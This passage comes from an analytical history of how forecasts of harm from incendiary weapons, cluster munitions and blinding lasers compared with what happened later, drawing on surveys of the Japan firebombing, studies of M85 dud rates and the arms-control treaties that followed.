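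Yokohama fits the same pattern. Bombers destroyed 47% of the city of 900,000 in less than an hour, and fewer than 5,000 people died, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946). The website of the 6th Bomb Group, which flew in the campaign, reproduces the passage. The forecasters had in effect applied the death rate of a first, unexpected firestorm to six cities, although five of them would have had warning.

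The total is harder to score because the counts differ so much. Searle considers the Tokyo police figure almost certainly too low, and historians often use about 100,000 deaths for that night. The Survey put killed and injured together at about 185,000, roughly 1.5 times the police total. For the whole country it counted about 330,000 dead, including those at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Even if all of them had died in the six cities, the forecast would have been 1.8 times too high. Excluding deaths from the atomic bombs, which killed more than 100,000, it was at least 2.5 times too high. But a separate Survey study, which interviewed a sample of Japanese after the war, implied some 900,000 deaths nationwide. On that count the forecast may have been close. The lower figures rest on local records and are probably closer to the truth, although fires that destroyed whole districts also destroyed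 records and killed people who could have helped establish who lived there.

The planners expected the air force to burn all six cities within a few weeks, before Japan could recover. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Effects of Air Attack on Osaka Kobe Kyoto*, the mass raids on the major cities ran from 9 March to 15 June, about fourteen weeks. The bombers ran out of incendiaries after ten days and waited almost a month for more, so the people of Tokyo, at least, had a month to prepare between attacks. The forecast also did not cover the sixty or so other cities that the bombers went on to burn, so the scale of use was well above the plan.

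The economic forecast is the hardest to check. Planners argued that burning homes would stop production because so many families made parts for the arms industry in small workshops. Searle reports that the post-war survey found they had exaggerated this everywhere except Tokyo. In the March raid Tokyo lost 18% of its industrial area and 63% of its commercial area. But by 1945 the naval blockade was also starving factories of raw materials, so a fall in output cannot be attributed to fire alone.

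Predictions of panic did badly again. William McGovern of the Office of Strategic Services, the American intelligence agency, told the committee that the Japanese had feared fire since childhood and would demand surrender after a few great raids. Barrett (2026) points out in *Cities Reduced to Ashes* that the fire raids killed at least 200,000 people without forcing a surrender. Japan surrendered in August, after two atomic bombs and the Soviet Union's entry into the war. American officers were also wrong about the risk to their own side. Some flak experts thought a low-altitude attack on Tokyo would be suicidal, and intelligence officers warned that the defences might destroy 70% of the bombers. The Americans lost 14 aircraft, about 4% of those that set out.

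Historians disagree about what the 1944 estimate meant to the people who made the decision. Ralph argues that they improvised, because Arnold accepted the committee's report as one option among many, set no timetable, and pressed General Curtis LeMay so hard for results that LeMay changed tactics on his own authority. Searle argues that the raids carried out plans dating from 1943, and that both those plans and the crews' target sheet for 9 March listed casualties among workers as an intended effect. Both accounts agree that the air force had an estimate of more than half a million deaths six months before the raid. An attacker can treat such an estimate as a reason to go ahead, and this one did not prevent the raid.

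### What the experts said about napalm

American aircraft dropped large amounts of napalm, a jellied fuel, in Korea and Vietnam. In 1971 the UN General Assembly asked for a study of it, and a group of government-appointed experts reported in October 1972. The experts made three predictions that later evidence can test. First, incendiaries used over an area would harm both civilians and soldiers because fire spreads, and civilians would often fare worse because they had less protection. Second, the burns would be unusually painful, deep and slow to heal. Third, treating them would take more skilled staff, blood and hospital time than most countries had, especially in a war.

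The experts gave no estimate of how many people would be hurt, so their forecast cannot be scored. It largely projected what had already happened in Japan and Vietnam onto the next war. They concluded that states should work towards a ban on the use, production and stockpiling of napalm and other incendiaries.

States agreed on much less. Protocol III to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts the use of incendiary weapons but not their production. More than 110 states have joined it, including Russia, Ukraine, Lebanon and, since 2009, the United States, but Israel has not.

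Napalm did become rarer in the big armies. The United States destroyed the last of its Vietnam-era stock in 2001, though its aircraft dropped a similar firebomb, the Mark 77, in Iraq in 2003. The 1972 report may therefore have been a self-defeating forecast, one that helped prevent the harm it predicted. The same UN debate led to the treaty, which is some evidence for this. But guided bombs could also explain the decline, because an air force that can hit a bunker directly has less reason to burn the area around it.

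### A definition that depends on design

Protocol III covers a weapon only if it is "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or to burn people. It excludes munitions with "incidental" incendiary effects, such as illuminating flares, tracers, and smoke or signalling systems. It also excludes weapons that combine blast or armour-piercing effects with fire, as long as the fire is not specifically designed to burn people.

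The treaty forbids attacking civilians with any incendiary weapon it covers, as other law already did. It also forbids armed forces to drop these weapons from aircraft on a military target inside a concentration of civilians, such as a town or a refugee camp, whatever precautions they take. Attacking such a target with incendiary artillery or rockets may be lawful if the target is clearly separated from the civilians and the attacker takes all feasible precautions. The treaty also protects forests, unless soldiers are using them for cover.

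The distinction between air-delivered and ground-launched incendiary weapons made sense to negotiators who remembered Tokyo and Vietnam, where the fire came from aircraft. But how far the fire spreads matters more to people on the ground than how it was delivered. Russia's Grad, a truck-mounted launcher, can fire forty rockets in a salvo, and one incendiary rocket scatters 180 burning capsules. A small drone that drops a single burning grenade comes under a stricter rule than the Grad does.

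The definition also relies on a forecast, because classifying a munition by its design assumes that troops will use it as its designers intended. The weapon review makes the same assumption when it looks only at normal or expected use. White phosphorus is a case in which that assumption failed.

### White phosphorus

White phosphorus catches fire when it meets air and makes thick white smoke. Armies use it to hide troops, mark targets and light up the ground. It burns at more than 800 °C, sticks to skin, and can reignite in a wound when a doctor removes the dressing. The American M825A1 artillery shell bursts in the air and scatters 116 felt wedges soaked in the chemical over a circle up to 250 metres across. Protocol III does not restrict this shell because it is designed to make smoke.

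American troops fired white phosphorus in the battle for the Iraqi city of Fallujah in November 2004. Officials at first said the troops had used it only for illumination. In 2005, artillerymen who had fought there wrote in the army's magazine *Field Artillery* that they had fired it at insurgents in trenches and holes to drive them out, and then killed them with high explosive. They called these "shake and bake" missions. The Pentagon then confirmed that troops had used white phosphorus as an incendiary against enemy fighters. The United States had not yet joined Protocol III, but membership would have changed little, because the protocol defines incendiary weapons by what they are designed for, and these shells were designed to make smoke. An Italian documentary claimed that the shells had burned many civilians, but no reliable count exists to confirm or refute this.

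During the war of December 2008 and January 2009, the Israeli army burst white phosphorus shells over built-up areas of Gaza. Human Rights Watch investigated several of these attacks for its 2009 report *Rain of Fire* and found that they had killed at least twelve civilians, seven of them children, and injured dozens. Shells also hit a UN compound and burned a warehouse full of aid. Doctors described deep burns that started smoking again during treatment, much as the experts of 1972 would have expected. In 2013 the Israeli army said it would stop using the shells in populated areas, with narrow exceptions.

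The reports resumed after October 2023. Human Rights Watch verified videos of white phosphorus bursting over Gaza City's port and over the border between Israel and Lebanon. The Israeli army denied having used it in Gaza. Amnesty International documented an attack on the Lebanese village of Dhayra on 16 October that injured at least nine civilians, and called for a war crimes investigation. By June 2024 Human Rights Watch had confirmed the use of white phosphorus in at least 17 municipalities in southern Lebanon, including over residential areas in five of them. Lebanon's health ministry had recorded 173 people injured by white phosphorus by then.

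### The armies' defence

The legal part of the armies' case is strong. The treaty's definition excludes smoke shells by name, and no other treaty bans them. Critics answer that the general rules of war still apply, including the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Human Rights Watch argues that shells bursting over houses violate those rules because no one can control where the wedges land. That objection concerns how armies use the shells and does not change their classification.

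The second part is a claim about harm. Commanders say that without smoke to hide their soldiers from anti-tank crews, they would have to fire far more explosive at the buildings where those crews might be. The United States made a similar argument when it joined Protocol III, reserving the right to use incendiaries against military targets among civilians where it judged that they would do less harm than the alternatives.

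The casualty figures are consistent with this claim, because they compare total harm and the claim concerns harm per use. The twelve documented deaths from white phosphorus were about 1% of the Palestinians killed in Gaza in the 2008–09 war. In Lebanon, Israeli explosives killed several hundred people, most of them fighters, over the months in which the ministry counted 173 white phosphorus injuries. Nobody can say whether a white phosphorus shell is more or less dangerous to civilians than an explosive shell without knowing how many were fired, and the Israeli army has not published that number.

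The comparison with explosives is also wrong in many cases. For a smokescreen, the alternative is another kind of smoke, and Israeli industry made smoke shells without white phosphorus at the time of the 2009 war. These do not leave burning wedges on roofs and in fields. White phosphorus smoke does form faster and hides soldiers better from thermal sights, but that military advantage is a separate argument from saving civilians. If an army wants to force people out of cover, as at Fallujah, the alternative is probably high explosive, and white phosphorus may do less damage to the surrounding streets. But then the troops are using the shell for its fire, so the reason for exempting it no longer applies.

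For years, Human Rights Watch has asked for a definition based on effects, which would close the gap by covering any munition that sets fires or burns people, whatever its maker intended. Armies object that this could also cover tracers, flares and many ordinary explosive shells. States could avoid that by applying the air-drop rule to white phosphorus alone, but they amend the convention's protocols by consensus, so one state can block the change.

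### Fire from drones

In September 2024, videos from Ukraine showed small drones flying along tree lines and pouring burning thermite on Russian positions. Soldiers called them "dragon drones". Thermite, a mixture of metal powder and iron oxide, burns at more than 2,000 °C and strips the leaves that hide trenches. Russian units soon flew their own thermite drones.

The munition is designed to start fires, so it meets the 1980 definition and Protocol III covers it, as the negotiators intended. Both countries are bound by the treaty. Because the munition is dropped from an aircraft, neither side may use it on a military target in a town. The treaty does allow its use on a tree line that conceals soldiers. The negotiators could not have known about the drone, but they foresaw this use of fire and wrote an exception for forests that hide troops.

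The experts of 1972 could not settle how often incendiary weapons would burn people, or whom they would burn. They worried about fires too large for anyone to control, whereas a drone operator can choose whom to burn. A small drone carries far less incendiary than a bomber, but it costs little and can follow one person into a trench or a doorway. The treaty's strictest rule depends on a concentration of civilians, so a civilian alone on a road is protected only by the general ban on attacking civilians. Reliable counts of people burned by these drones are scarce, and most of the known footage comes from the units that flew them, which have little reason to publish a strike that hit the wrong person.

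## Why did cluster munitions leave more unexploded bomblets than tests promised?

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters small explosive charges, called bomblets or submunitions, over an area that can be larger than a football field. Some bomblets fail to explode and stay in fields, gardens and trees until a clearance team removes them or somebody sets them off. Armies and diplomats have used the share that fails, called the dud rate, to forecast how much danger a cluster munition will leave behind. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024), a briefing for American lawmakers, some manufacturers put the dud rate of bomblets in US stocks at 2% to 5%, while clearance specialists have often reported 10% to 30%.

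The best evidence on this gap concerns the M85, an Israeli bomblet reputed to be the most reliable of its kind. The report *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compares the weapon's test results with the unexploded bomblets it left in Lebanon. Colin King was a former British Army bomb disposal officer, Ove Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and Grethe Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines.

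### What the makers promised

Israel Military Industries developed the M85 bomblet because American bomblets failed so often. A 155 mm artillery shell carries 49 M85s. An impact fuze should set off each bomblet when it hits the ground. If the impact fuze fails, a slow-burning charge should destroy the bomblet a few seconds later. This self-destruct fuze was the M85's main selling point.

Most owners claimed a dud rate below 1%. In a February 2007 letter to an Australian Senate inquiry, the manufacturer gave a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06% and compared it with United Nations figures of 20% to 40% for American bomblets. The comparison was misleading because the 0.06% came from tests and counted only duds whose fuzes had armed, meaning they were ready to fire, while the American figures were overall failure rates.

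When British forces fired shells carrying M85 bomblets in Iraq in 2003, their commanders assumed that 0.74% of the bomblets would fail to explode. They fired 2,098 shells, mostly around Basra. A Norwegian bomb disposal expert who worked there recalled finding two to four duds per shell, a failure rate of 4% to 8%, which would imply 4,000 to 8,000 duds in total. Nobody kept systematic records, so his recollection was reason for concern but could not establish the actual rate.

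### The test range

Norway also owned M85s. In July 2004 its government told a meeting on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that it would accept a dud rate of no more than 1% in any climate or terrain. The press then reported dud rates of 2.3% in a 2005 test of British M85s in Norway and 2.04% in a test of Norway's own. The defence minister ordered a bigger trial.

In the autumn of 2006, gunners fired 192 shells at an almost flat field of sand and gravel, 400 by 600 metres, at Hjerkinn in the Norwegian mountains. Sensors recorded the time and position of each explosion, and bomb disposal soldiers searched for unexploded bomblets. Of 9,408 bomblets, 104 failed, or 1.11%. The failure rate was 0.92% with a smaller propellant charge and 1.47% with a larger one, because a faster shell also spins faster and puts more strain on the bomblets as they leave it.

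The trial was careful by the standards of the field, and the Norwegians published the results, which few governments do. But it hardly tested the self-destruct fuze. Gravel is ideal for impact fuzes, so only 35 bomblets armed but failed to explode on landing. The self-destruct fuze set off 26 of them. Without it, the dud rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%.

### Counting duds in southern Lebanon

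Israel fired about four million bomblets into southern Lebanon during its 34-day war with Hezbollah in 2006. The local mine action centre estimated that about a quarter failed, which would have left about a million duds. Most of the bomblets were older American types without self-destruct fuzes, but some were M85s.

The Israeli army did not release the number of M85 shells it had fired, or their targets, so King and colleagues had to estimate the numbers of both duds and shells from evidence on the ground. They confirmed that M85s had landed at 19 places and examined six of these in detail. At four of the six, a trained team searched the surface and then used detectors to a depth of 20 centimetres. The researchers also counted duds that the Lebanese army had already destroyed, if they could establish exactly where each had been. To estimate the number of shells, they looked for craters, empty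 casings and the base parts that fall off when a shell opens. They got firm results at three sites.

| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Dud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East of Aytaroun | at most 4 | 196 | at least 19 | at least 9.6% |
| South-east of Aytaroun | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Baflieh | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |
| All three | 8 | 392 | 42 | 10.7% |

One of the 19 duds at the first site had already exploded and killed a goat. At the other three sites, the team could not establish how many shells had landed and gave no dud rate, but there were far more duds than a 1% rate could plausibly explain. A film showed about 20 duds on one plot 50 metres square. At a 1% rate, about 40 shells would have had to hit that plot to leave so many.

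Some of the surveyors' choices lowered the result. They left out every shell that had opened too close to the ground or crashed unopened, because they wanted to measure failures of the bomblets, not of the gun crew or the shell. At Baflieh this excluded 43 duds from three shells. Those duds were as dangerous to farmers as the six that were counted, and including them would have raised the rate for the whole site to 25%.

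The survey's result was also higher because the mine action centre recorded a place only after someone had found duds there, so a shell whose bomblets all exploded could never enter the sample. The true average for all M85s in Lebanon may therefore have been below 10%. Another clearance group estimated 1.5% to 3% at one site after a quick visit, although it expected a full search to find more. But this bias cannot explain the gap between the survey and the 1% claim. If one bomblet in a hundred failed, independently of the others, a shell with 49 would leave six or more duds about once in every 100,000 firings.

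Norway's government paid for the study while leading a campaign to ban cluster munitions, and Norwegian People's Aid also wanted the ban. This is a reason for caution, but the team published its maps, counting rules and exclusions. A sceptic could also have asked Israel for the firing data, which would have settled the question.

The usual forecast was about a tenth of what the survey found.

### Why the battlefield was worse

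Soft ground, mud, snow and thick vegetation can cushion a bomblet so that its impact fuze does not fire. Tired or frightened crews set the shell's timer wrongly or misjudge the distance, and if a shell opens too low, its bomblets have no time to arm. Heat, damp and poor storage damage old ammunition. Bomblets also scrape against each other as the spinning shell throws them out, collide in the air, or are hit by fragments from a neighbour that explodes early. The team at the Hjerkinn range also found damage from scraping, collisions and fragments, but the other causes were mostly absent there.

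The standard battlefield difficulties were largely absent from Lebanon too. The ground was mostly hard, the weather was good, and Israeli gunners were firing from their own territory with nobody shelling them. King and colleagues took this to mean that the M85 would do even worse elsewhere. These conditions also mean that battlefield difficulties cannot explain most of the gap between 1% and 10%.

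The condition of the duds is a better clue. At Hjerkinn only nine of the 104 duds had armed, about 0.1% of all the bomblets fired. In Lebanon about half of the duds had armed, or some 5% of the bomblets. Failures before arming were therefore about five times as common in Lebanon as on the range, and failures after arming about fifty times as common. A bomblet that arms, hits hard ground and fails to explode probably has a faulty explosive part, and explosive parts such as the self-destruct delay tend to age faster than metal ones. The bomblets in Lebanon dated from 1990 and were about 16 years old, while the Norwegian ones were eight or nine. King and colleagues doubted that such a small age difference mattered much, but they had no better explanation for the armed duds.

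Leon Springer, who ran the US Army's fuze office, told an expert meeting in 2007 that no test of ammunition could adequately replace actual ageing.

### The "non-hazardous" duds

The 0.06% figure measured danger accurately only if unarmed duds were harmless. Some governments accepted that idea. In 2007 Germany proposed an international limit of 1% that would count only "dangerous" duds, meaning armed ones. A type of bomblet that left 350 duds out of 5,000 in a test would pass if only 35 of the duds had armed, because its counted dud rate would be 0.7% instead of 7%.

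Norwegian scientists tested whether unarmed duds were safe, expecting that they would be. They put 133 duds from the 2006 trial into cement mixers for up to half an hour each to imitate rough handling and transport. Thirty-two of them (24%) exploded. The M85 exploded less often than the other type, a German bomblet (18 of 93 against 14 of 40).

The 24% shows that a count of armed duds leaves out weapons that can kill, but it is not the chance that a child who picks up a dud will be hurt. Half an hour in a cement mixer is rougher than most things that happen to a dud, and far fewer went off when the scientists dropped them 12 metres onto a steel floor. Even by the makers' own measure, the forecast was very poor, because the 5% rate of armed duds in Lebanon was 83 times the forecast of 0.06%.

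### How many faultless trials prove 1%?

If exactly 1% of bomblets fail, the chance that one works is 0.99, and the chance that *n* in a row work is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1% needs a run so long that it would happen less than 5% of the time at a rate of 1%:

0.99²⁹⁸ = 0.0500, just above 5%

0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495, just below 5%

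To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of bomblets fail, a tester needs 299 bomblets that all work. If one fails, the test needs 473 in total, and if three fail, 773. A claim of 0.06% needs 4,992 without a failure. The better Norwegian result was 58 duds in 6,272, or 0.92%, which is too close to 1% to show with that confidence that the true rate is lower. About 49 duds or fewer would have been enough.

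That arithmetic accounts only for chance. A run of 299 successes on gravel is evidence that fewer than 1% fail on gravel, with bomblets of that age fired from that gun. More trials on the same field would not have revealed what happened in Lebanon. Testers could fire into mud, orchards and snow, but someone would have to find every dud there, which is slow and dangerous.

If all four million bomblets fired into Lebanon had met the 1% standard, they would have left 40,000 duds. A 10% failure rate would have left 400,000, and a 25% rate a million. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Landmine Action suspected that 1% had become the standard because it was the lowest rate that makers thought they could reach in tests. Nobody seems to have derived it from an estimate of how many people the remaining duds would hurt.

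### The case for self-destruct bomblets

The M85 did fail much less often than the older American bomblets around it. If every bomblet fired into Lebanon had performed like the M85s in the survey, there would have been 600,000 fewer duds. A government that will use cluster munitions anyway does less lasting harm with the more reliable type, and a ban on only the worst types might win support from states that would never accept a complete ban. Britain argued for exempting bomblets with self-destruct fuzes on roughly these grounds.

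How much of the improvement came from the self-destruct fuze is uncertain. In the Norwegian trials, it worked about three-quarters of the time when the main fuze failed. If it did the same in Lebanon, the 5% of bomblets that armed and still failed would have been 20% without it. Adding the bomblets that never armed brings the total to about 25%, the same as the estimate for all types in that war. This calculation probably overstates the fuze's effect. The M85's two fuzes share one detonator, so a bad detonator disables both, and the self-destruct fuze may have prevented few duds. Israel also fired a nearly identical bomblet without the self-destruct fuze, which made a direct comparison possible. King and colleagues confirmed 11 places where it had landed, but gave no dud rate for it.

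The objections go beyond reliability. An M85 dud can go off in two ways, and clearance teams cannot make an armed one safe by hand as they can with some simpler types. Human Rights Watch argued that British forces in Iraq took less care about where they fired because they had been promised few duds. A lower dud rate can also encourage armies to fire more, and a bomblet that fails 10% of the time leaves as many duds as one that fails 25% of the time if the army uses two and a half times as many.

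### The ban of 2008

Negotiations on cluster munitions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons moved slowly, so Norway began separate talks in 2007. Governments agreed the text of the Convention on Cluster Munitions in May 2008, and it took effect in August 2010. It bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of cluster munitions, and sets no dud rate below which a weapon is allowed. To be exempt, a weapon must, among other design requirements, contain fewer than ten bomblets, each heavier than four kilograms and able to find and attack a single target, with electronic systems to destroy or disable it if it fails. The M85 meets none of these requirements.

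The treaty changed what its members do. No state party is confirmed to have used these weapons since joining, and 42 members have destroyed stocks that held 179 million bomblets, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026), which summarises the campaign's annual *Cluster Munition Monitor*. Many members had no wars in prospect, so some of the forecast harm would not have happened even without the treaty. At most, the warning kept its own forecast from coming true among the 112 states that acted on it. The United States, Russia, China, Israel, India and Pakistan have stayed out. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the yearly UN resolution supporting the treaty. Only Russia also voted against it, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor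 2026* (2026), the German summary of the Monitor.

In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It said in its notice of withdrawal that self-destruct and safety mechanisms had advanced since 2008. Norwegian People's Aid replied in the September 2025 re-release of its study *M85* (2007) that no new cluster munition on the market or in development meaningfully changes the study's conclusions.

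### The 1% promise in American policy

Human Rights Watch reported that in January 2001 the US defence secretary, William Cohen, tried to solve the problem by ordering that bomblets reaching the decision on full production from the 2005 financial year onwards must have a dud rate below 1%. Human Rights Watch's *Time to Take Stock* points out that the order applied to new purchases but not to the existing stockpile.

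A second policy, in June 2008, covered the existing stockpile. After 2018, American forces were to use only cluster munitions that left less than 1% of their bomblets unexploded, and no commander could waive the rule. In December 2008 the Army stopped buying one rocket warhead because up to 5% of its bomblets failed. Replacements came slowly, and on 30 November 2017 the deputy defence secretary, Patrick Shanahan, dropped the deadline thirteen months before it took effect. Human Rights Watch's *US Embraces Cluster Munitions* (2017) describes this as an indefinite delay. Commanders may now use the old munitions in extreme situations until enough better ones exist. The 2017 memorandum also loosened the rule for new weapons, which may either meet the 1% standard or have "advanced features" that reduce the risk from duds.

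Shanahan argued that cluster munitions may do less incidental damage than ordinary shells would in the same attack. State Department officials made a related point in 2008, saying that armies without cluster munitions would fire more massed artillery and rockets. Nobody has published the counts of shells and casualties that would test this, and the same is true of the similar defence of white phosphorus.

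Since 2009, a separate law has allowed the United States to export cluster munitions only if no more than 1% of their bomblets are left unexploded "across the range of intended operational environments". This is far harder to achieve than on a gravel range alone. But the limit applies to failures "after arming", so it appears to leave out bomblets that never armed, which made up nine in ten of the duds at Hjerkinn.

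### Shells for Ukraine

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that it would send Ukraine 155 mm cluster shells. Defence officials said that live-fire tests had shown a dud rate of 2.35% or less, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *US explains why its cluster munitions pose less of a threat* (2023). Colin Kahl, the under secretary of defence for policy, told reporters that five sets of tests between 1998 and 2020 supported the figure, but he would not release them because they were classified. According to Inside Defense, he said that more worrying numbers in the press came from tests in the 1980s. He also called the shells "pretty close to 1%", the limit on dud rates, although 2.35% is more than twice that, and noted that the president could waive the limit on national security grounds.

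His account of the older numbers is doubtful. Human Rights Watch found that Army figures from 2000 gave the bomblets in one model, the M864, a dud rate of 14%, while a Pentagon report to Congress gave 3%. The reason for the difference is not known. Oman Observer's *Cluster weapons U.S. is Sending Ukraine often fail to detonate* (2023) reported that the shells hold the same small grenades as those fired in the 1991 Gulf War, and that the dud rate in combat had been about 16%, roughly seven times the Pentagon's figure of 2.35%. Each M864 releases 72 bomblets, so it would leave about ten duds at a 14% rate, compared with fewer than two at 2.35%.

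Nobody has yet measured the dud rate in Ukraine. Officials defended the shipment partly by comparing the American shells with Russian ones, whose dud rates Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, put at 30% to 40% in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). This compares a test result for the American shells with an apparent field estimate for the Russian ones, the same mismatch as in the M85 letter to Australia. Sullivan's stronger argument was that Ukraine would be firing on its own land, had asked for the shells, and was running out of ordinary ones. Deliveries may continue, because in August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to move nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine.

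### The new shell

The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* revealed that in September 2025 the Pentagon signed a $210 million contract with Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company, for a new 155 mm shell, the XM1208. The shell releases nine bomblets that burst in the air and throw out tungsten fragments, and its designers aimed for a dud rate below 1%. An Army spokesman said the shell had passed all the required tests. No public data exist on how it performs in war, although Israel may have fired the Israeli version in Lebanon.

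| Shell | Bomblets | Official dud rate | Duds per shell | Other estimate | Duds per shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M85 type | 49 | under 1% | under 0.5 | about 10%, Lebanon survey | 5 |
| M864 | 72 | 2.35% or less | under 1.7 | 14%, Army figures of 2000 | 10 |
| XM1208 | 9 | under 1% | under 0.1 | none public | |

The new shell's biggest advantage is that it carries so few bomblets. Military Times' *US Army wants to manufacture 30,000 155mm cluster shells per year* (2025) gives the Army's production goal. If a year's output were all XM1208s and 1% of the bomblets failed, they would leave 2,700 duds. If the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, as it was for the M85, they would leave 27,000. The same number of M864s would leave about 51,000 at the Pentagon's claimed failure rate. Bomblets can be counted without a test range, so their number is the part of the forecast least likely to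 be wrong.

### What the dud rate leaves out

Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition. Attacks caused 946 of these casualties (89%), nearly all presumably from bomblets that worked, and remnants caused the other 117. A dud rate of zero would have prevented at most the 11% caused by remnants, and it would have meant slightly more explosions during the attacks.

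In 2024, attacks caused 257 recorded casualties and remnants caused 57, according to Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). The total more than tripled in 2025. Part of the rise may come from recording, because the 2024 figures excluded soldiers for lack of reliable reports, while 13% of the 2025 casualties whose status was known were not civilians. But civilian casualties alone nearly tripled. Many cases went unreported in both years.

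Over a longer period the proportions reverse, because duds can go on hurting people for fifty years after an attack. The Monitor has documented more than 24,800 casualties since the 1960s, and according to The Intercept three-quarters came from remnants. In Laos, where the United States dropped cluster bombs in the 1960s and 1970s, between 9 and 27 million unexploded bomblets were left and have caused more than 10,000 casualties so far, or roughly one for every 900 to 2,700 duds. If the same ratio applied in southern Lebanon, its million duds would eventually hurt between 370 and 1,100 people. A 1% dud rate would have left 40,000 duds, which would hurt between 15 and 44. These figures give only the order of magnitude, since the ratio must vary a great deal with how many people farm the land and how fast clearance teams arrive.

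The dud rate was worth forecasting, but it is only one of several factors, and it became the whole argument because a laboratory could measure it. A useful forecast of the lasting harm would multiply the number of bomblets by the dud rate and by the chance that each dud hurts someone before anyone removes it. Governments have rarely published the number of bomblets in advance, and the chance of injury depends on funding for clearance. In 2025 a freeze on American aid interrupted clearance in several regions. The states in the treaty destroyed 64,898 remnants that year, and at that pace a million duds would take about fifteen years to destroy.

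Forecasting the immediate harm would require predicting where armies would fire these weapons, which can't be learned from fuze tests. The remnant figures for Ukraine are only an early count, because people have yet to return to much of the land near the front. UN News' *Ukraine records highest toll from cluster munitions for third year running* (2025) reports that Loren Persi, who leads the Monitor's team, told reporters an accurate count there could take years, as it had in Syria and Yemen.

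## Would laser weapons have blinded soldiers in large numbers?

Doctors, lawyers and campaigners forecast that laser weapons would blind soldiers on a large scale. In October 1995 states agreed to forbid the use of blinding lasers, before any army was known to have fielded them in significant numbers. By contrast, governments banned cluster munitions only after decades of casualties. The mass blindings never happened, perhaps because the warning prevented them or because the forecast was wrong.

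Even a weak laser can harm the eye, because the eye focuses visible and near-infrared light onto a tiny spot on the retina, making the beam about 100,000 times more intense. A beam that would do nothing to skin can burn the retina or make it bleed, and doctors can seldom repair the damage. By the 1980s armies owned many lasers that could injure eyes. Most were rangefinders, which measure the distance to a target, or designators, which mark a target for a guided bomb.

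### What the Red Cross experts expected

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal, but it did not. Doswald-Beck (1996) recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that a few interested states opposed the idea and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. Staff at the ICRC, where she was a lawyer, then searched military journals, found several articles on lasers meant to blind, and called a meeting of experts.

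In June 1989 engineers, soldiers, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers met to discuss whether anyone would make laser weapons on any scale, whether the weapons would usually blind the people they were aimed at, and whether the law already forbade that. The meeting led to three more. In mid-1990 laser and eye specialists reviewed the technical and medical evidence, and that November surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries. In April 1991, 37 officials from 22 countries, attending in a personal capacity, discussed the findings with six of the scientists. They disagreed about the existing law, but the vast majority wanted a treaty specifically on these weapons.

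Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum that offers the ban on blinding lasers as a model for autonomous weapons, quotes experts' predictions about the lasers. The experts thought their spread would be "inevitable" if states allowed development to continue, partly because they would be light and easy to transport. They expected the lasers to reach repressive governments, terrorists and criminals, and rich countries to keep them to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. The ICRC predicted that a mass-produced blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle.

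The most specific number came from medical experts in 1990. According to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), they estimated that lasers would damage the sight of 25% to 50% of soldiers who went into battle without eye protection, enough to overwhelm any field hospital. They counted any reduction in visual performance as damage, which includes much more than blindness. They also assumed that the enemy had laser weapons and used them, and did not forecast how many armies would have them or how often they would fire them.

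American officials made similar forecasts about Soviet lasers. In a 1987 report, reproduced in Laser Wars' *That Time the Soviet Union Allegedly Used Lasers to Blind Mujahideen Fighters*, the CIA predicted "with high confidence" that the Soviet Union would field weapons designed specifically to blind people in the coming years. It thought unprotected Western soldiers would probably suffer "a significant number of eye casualties". *Laser Eye Protection* (1988), a report by a US Navy panel, also concluded that the threat was growing, and warned that a dazzled crew could lose its aircraft.

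### "Better blinded than killed"

Governments that wanted to keep the option of using blinding lasers argued that a blinded soldier was better off than a dead one, and that blindness was no worse than other battlefield injuries. US Army lawyers said lasers would be used only at ranges where the enemy already risked death from lawful weapons. Many officials agreed that the law should protect civilians but found it hard to accept that it should limit what soldiers do to each other in combat.

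The ICRC's *Blinding laser weapons*, a set of answers for sceptics, gave two replies. The first was that about 60% of war casualties survive and recover fully, whereas a soldier with a destroyed retina never recovers his sight. The second was that soldiers would use lasers in addition to their other weapons, because an attacker a kilometre away could not tell whether his beam had blinded anyone. The result would be just as many dead and many more blind.

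The second reply is a good answer to the claim that lasers would save lives, but it also suggests that armies would not want them much, since a soldier gains little from a weapon whose effect he cannot see. Human Rights Watch told governments outright that blinding lasers had very limited military value, and also that they would spread rapidly. Both can be true if the main buyers are terrorists and secret police, but it is hard to see why armies would then buy enough to bring the price down to that of a rifle.

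The ICRC answered the objection that the weapons were futuristic by citing the trade press. One journal reported in 1993 that 1,100 anti-personnel lasers were in field tests, and others forecast that full-scale manufacture would begin in the mid-1990s.

### The prototypes of 1995

That date was nearly right. In the spring of 1995 Norinco, a Chinese state arms company, showed its ZM-87 "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. The sales leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers as one of the weapon's main uses. Norinco claimed the laser could injure a naked eye at two to three kilometres, and the eye of someone looking through a sight with 7x magnification at up to five kilometres. The weapon weighed about 33 kilograms with its tripod.

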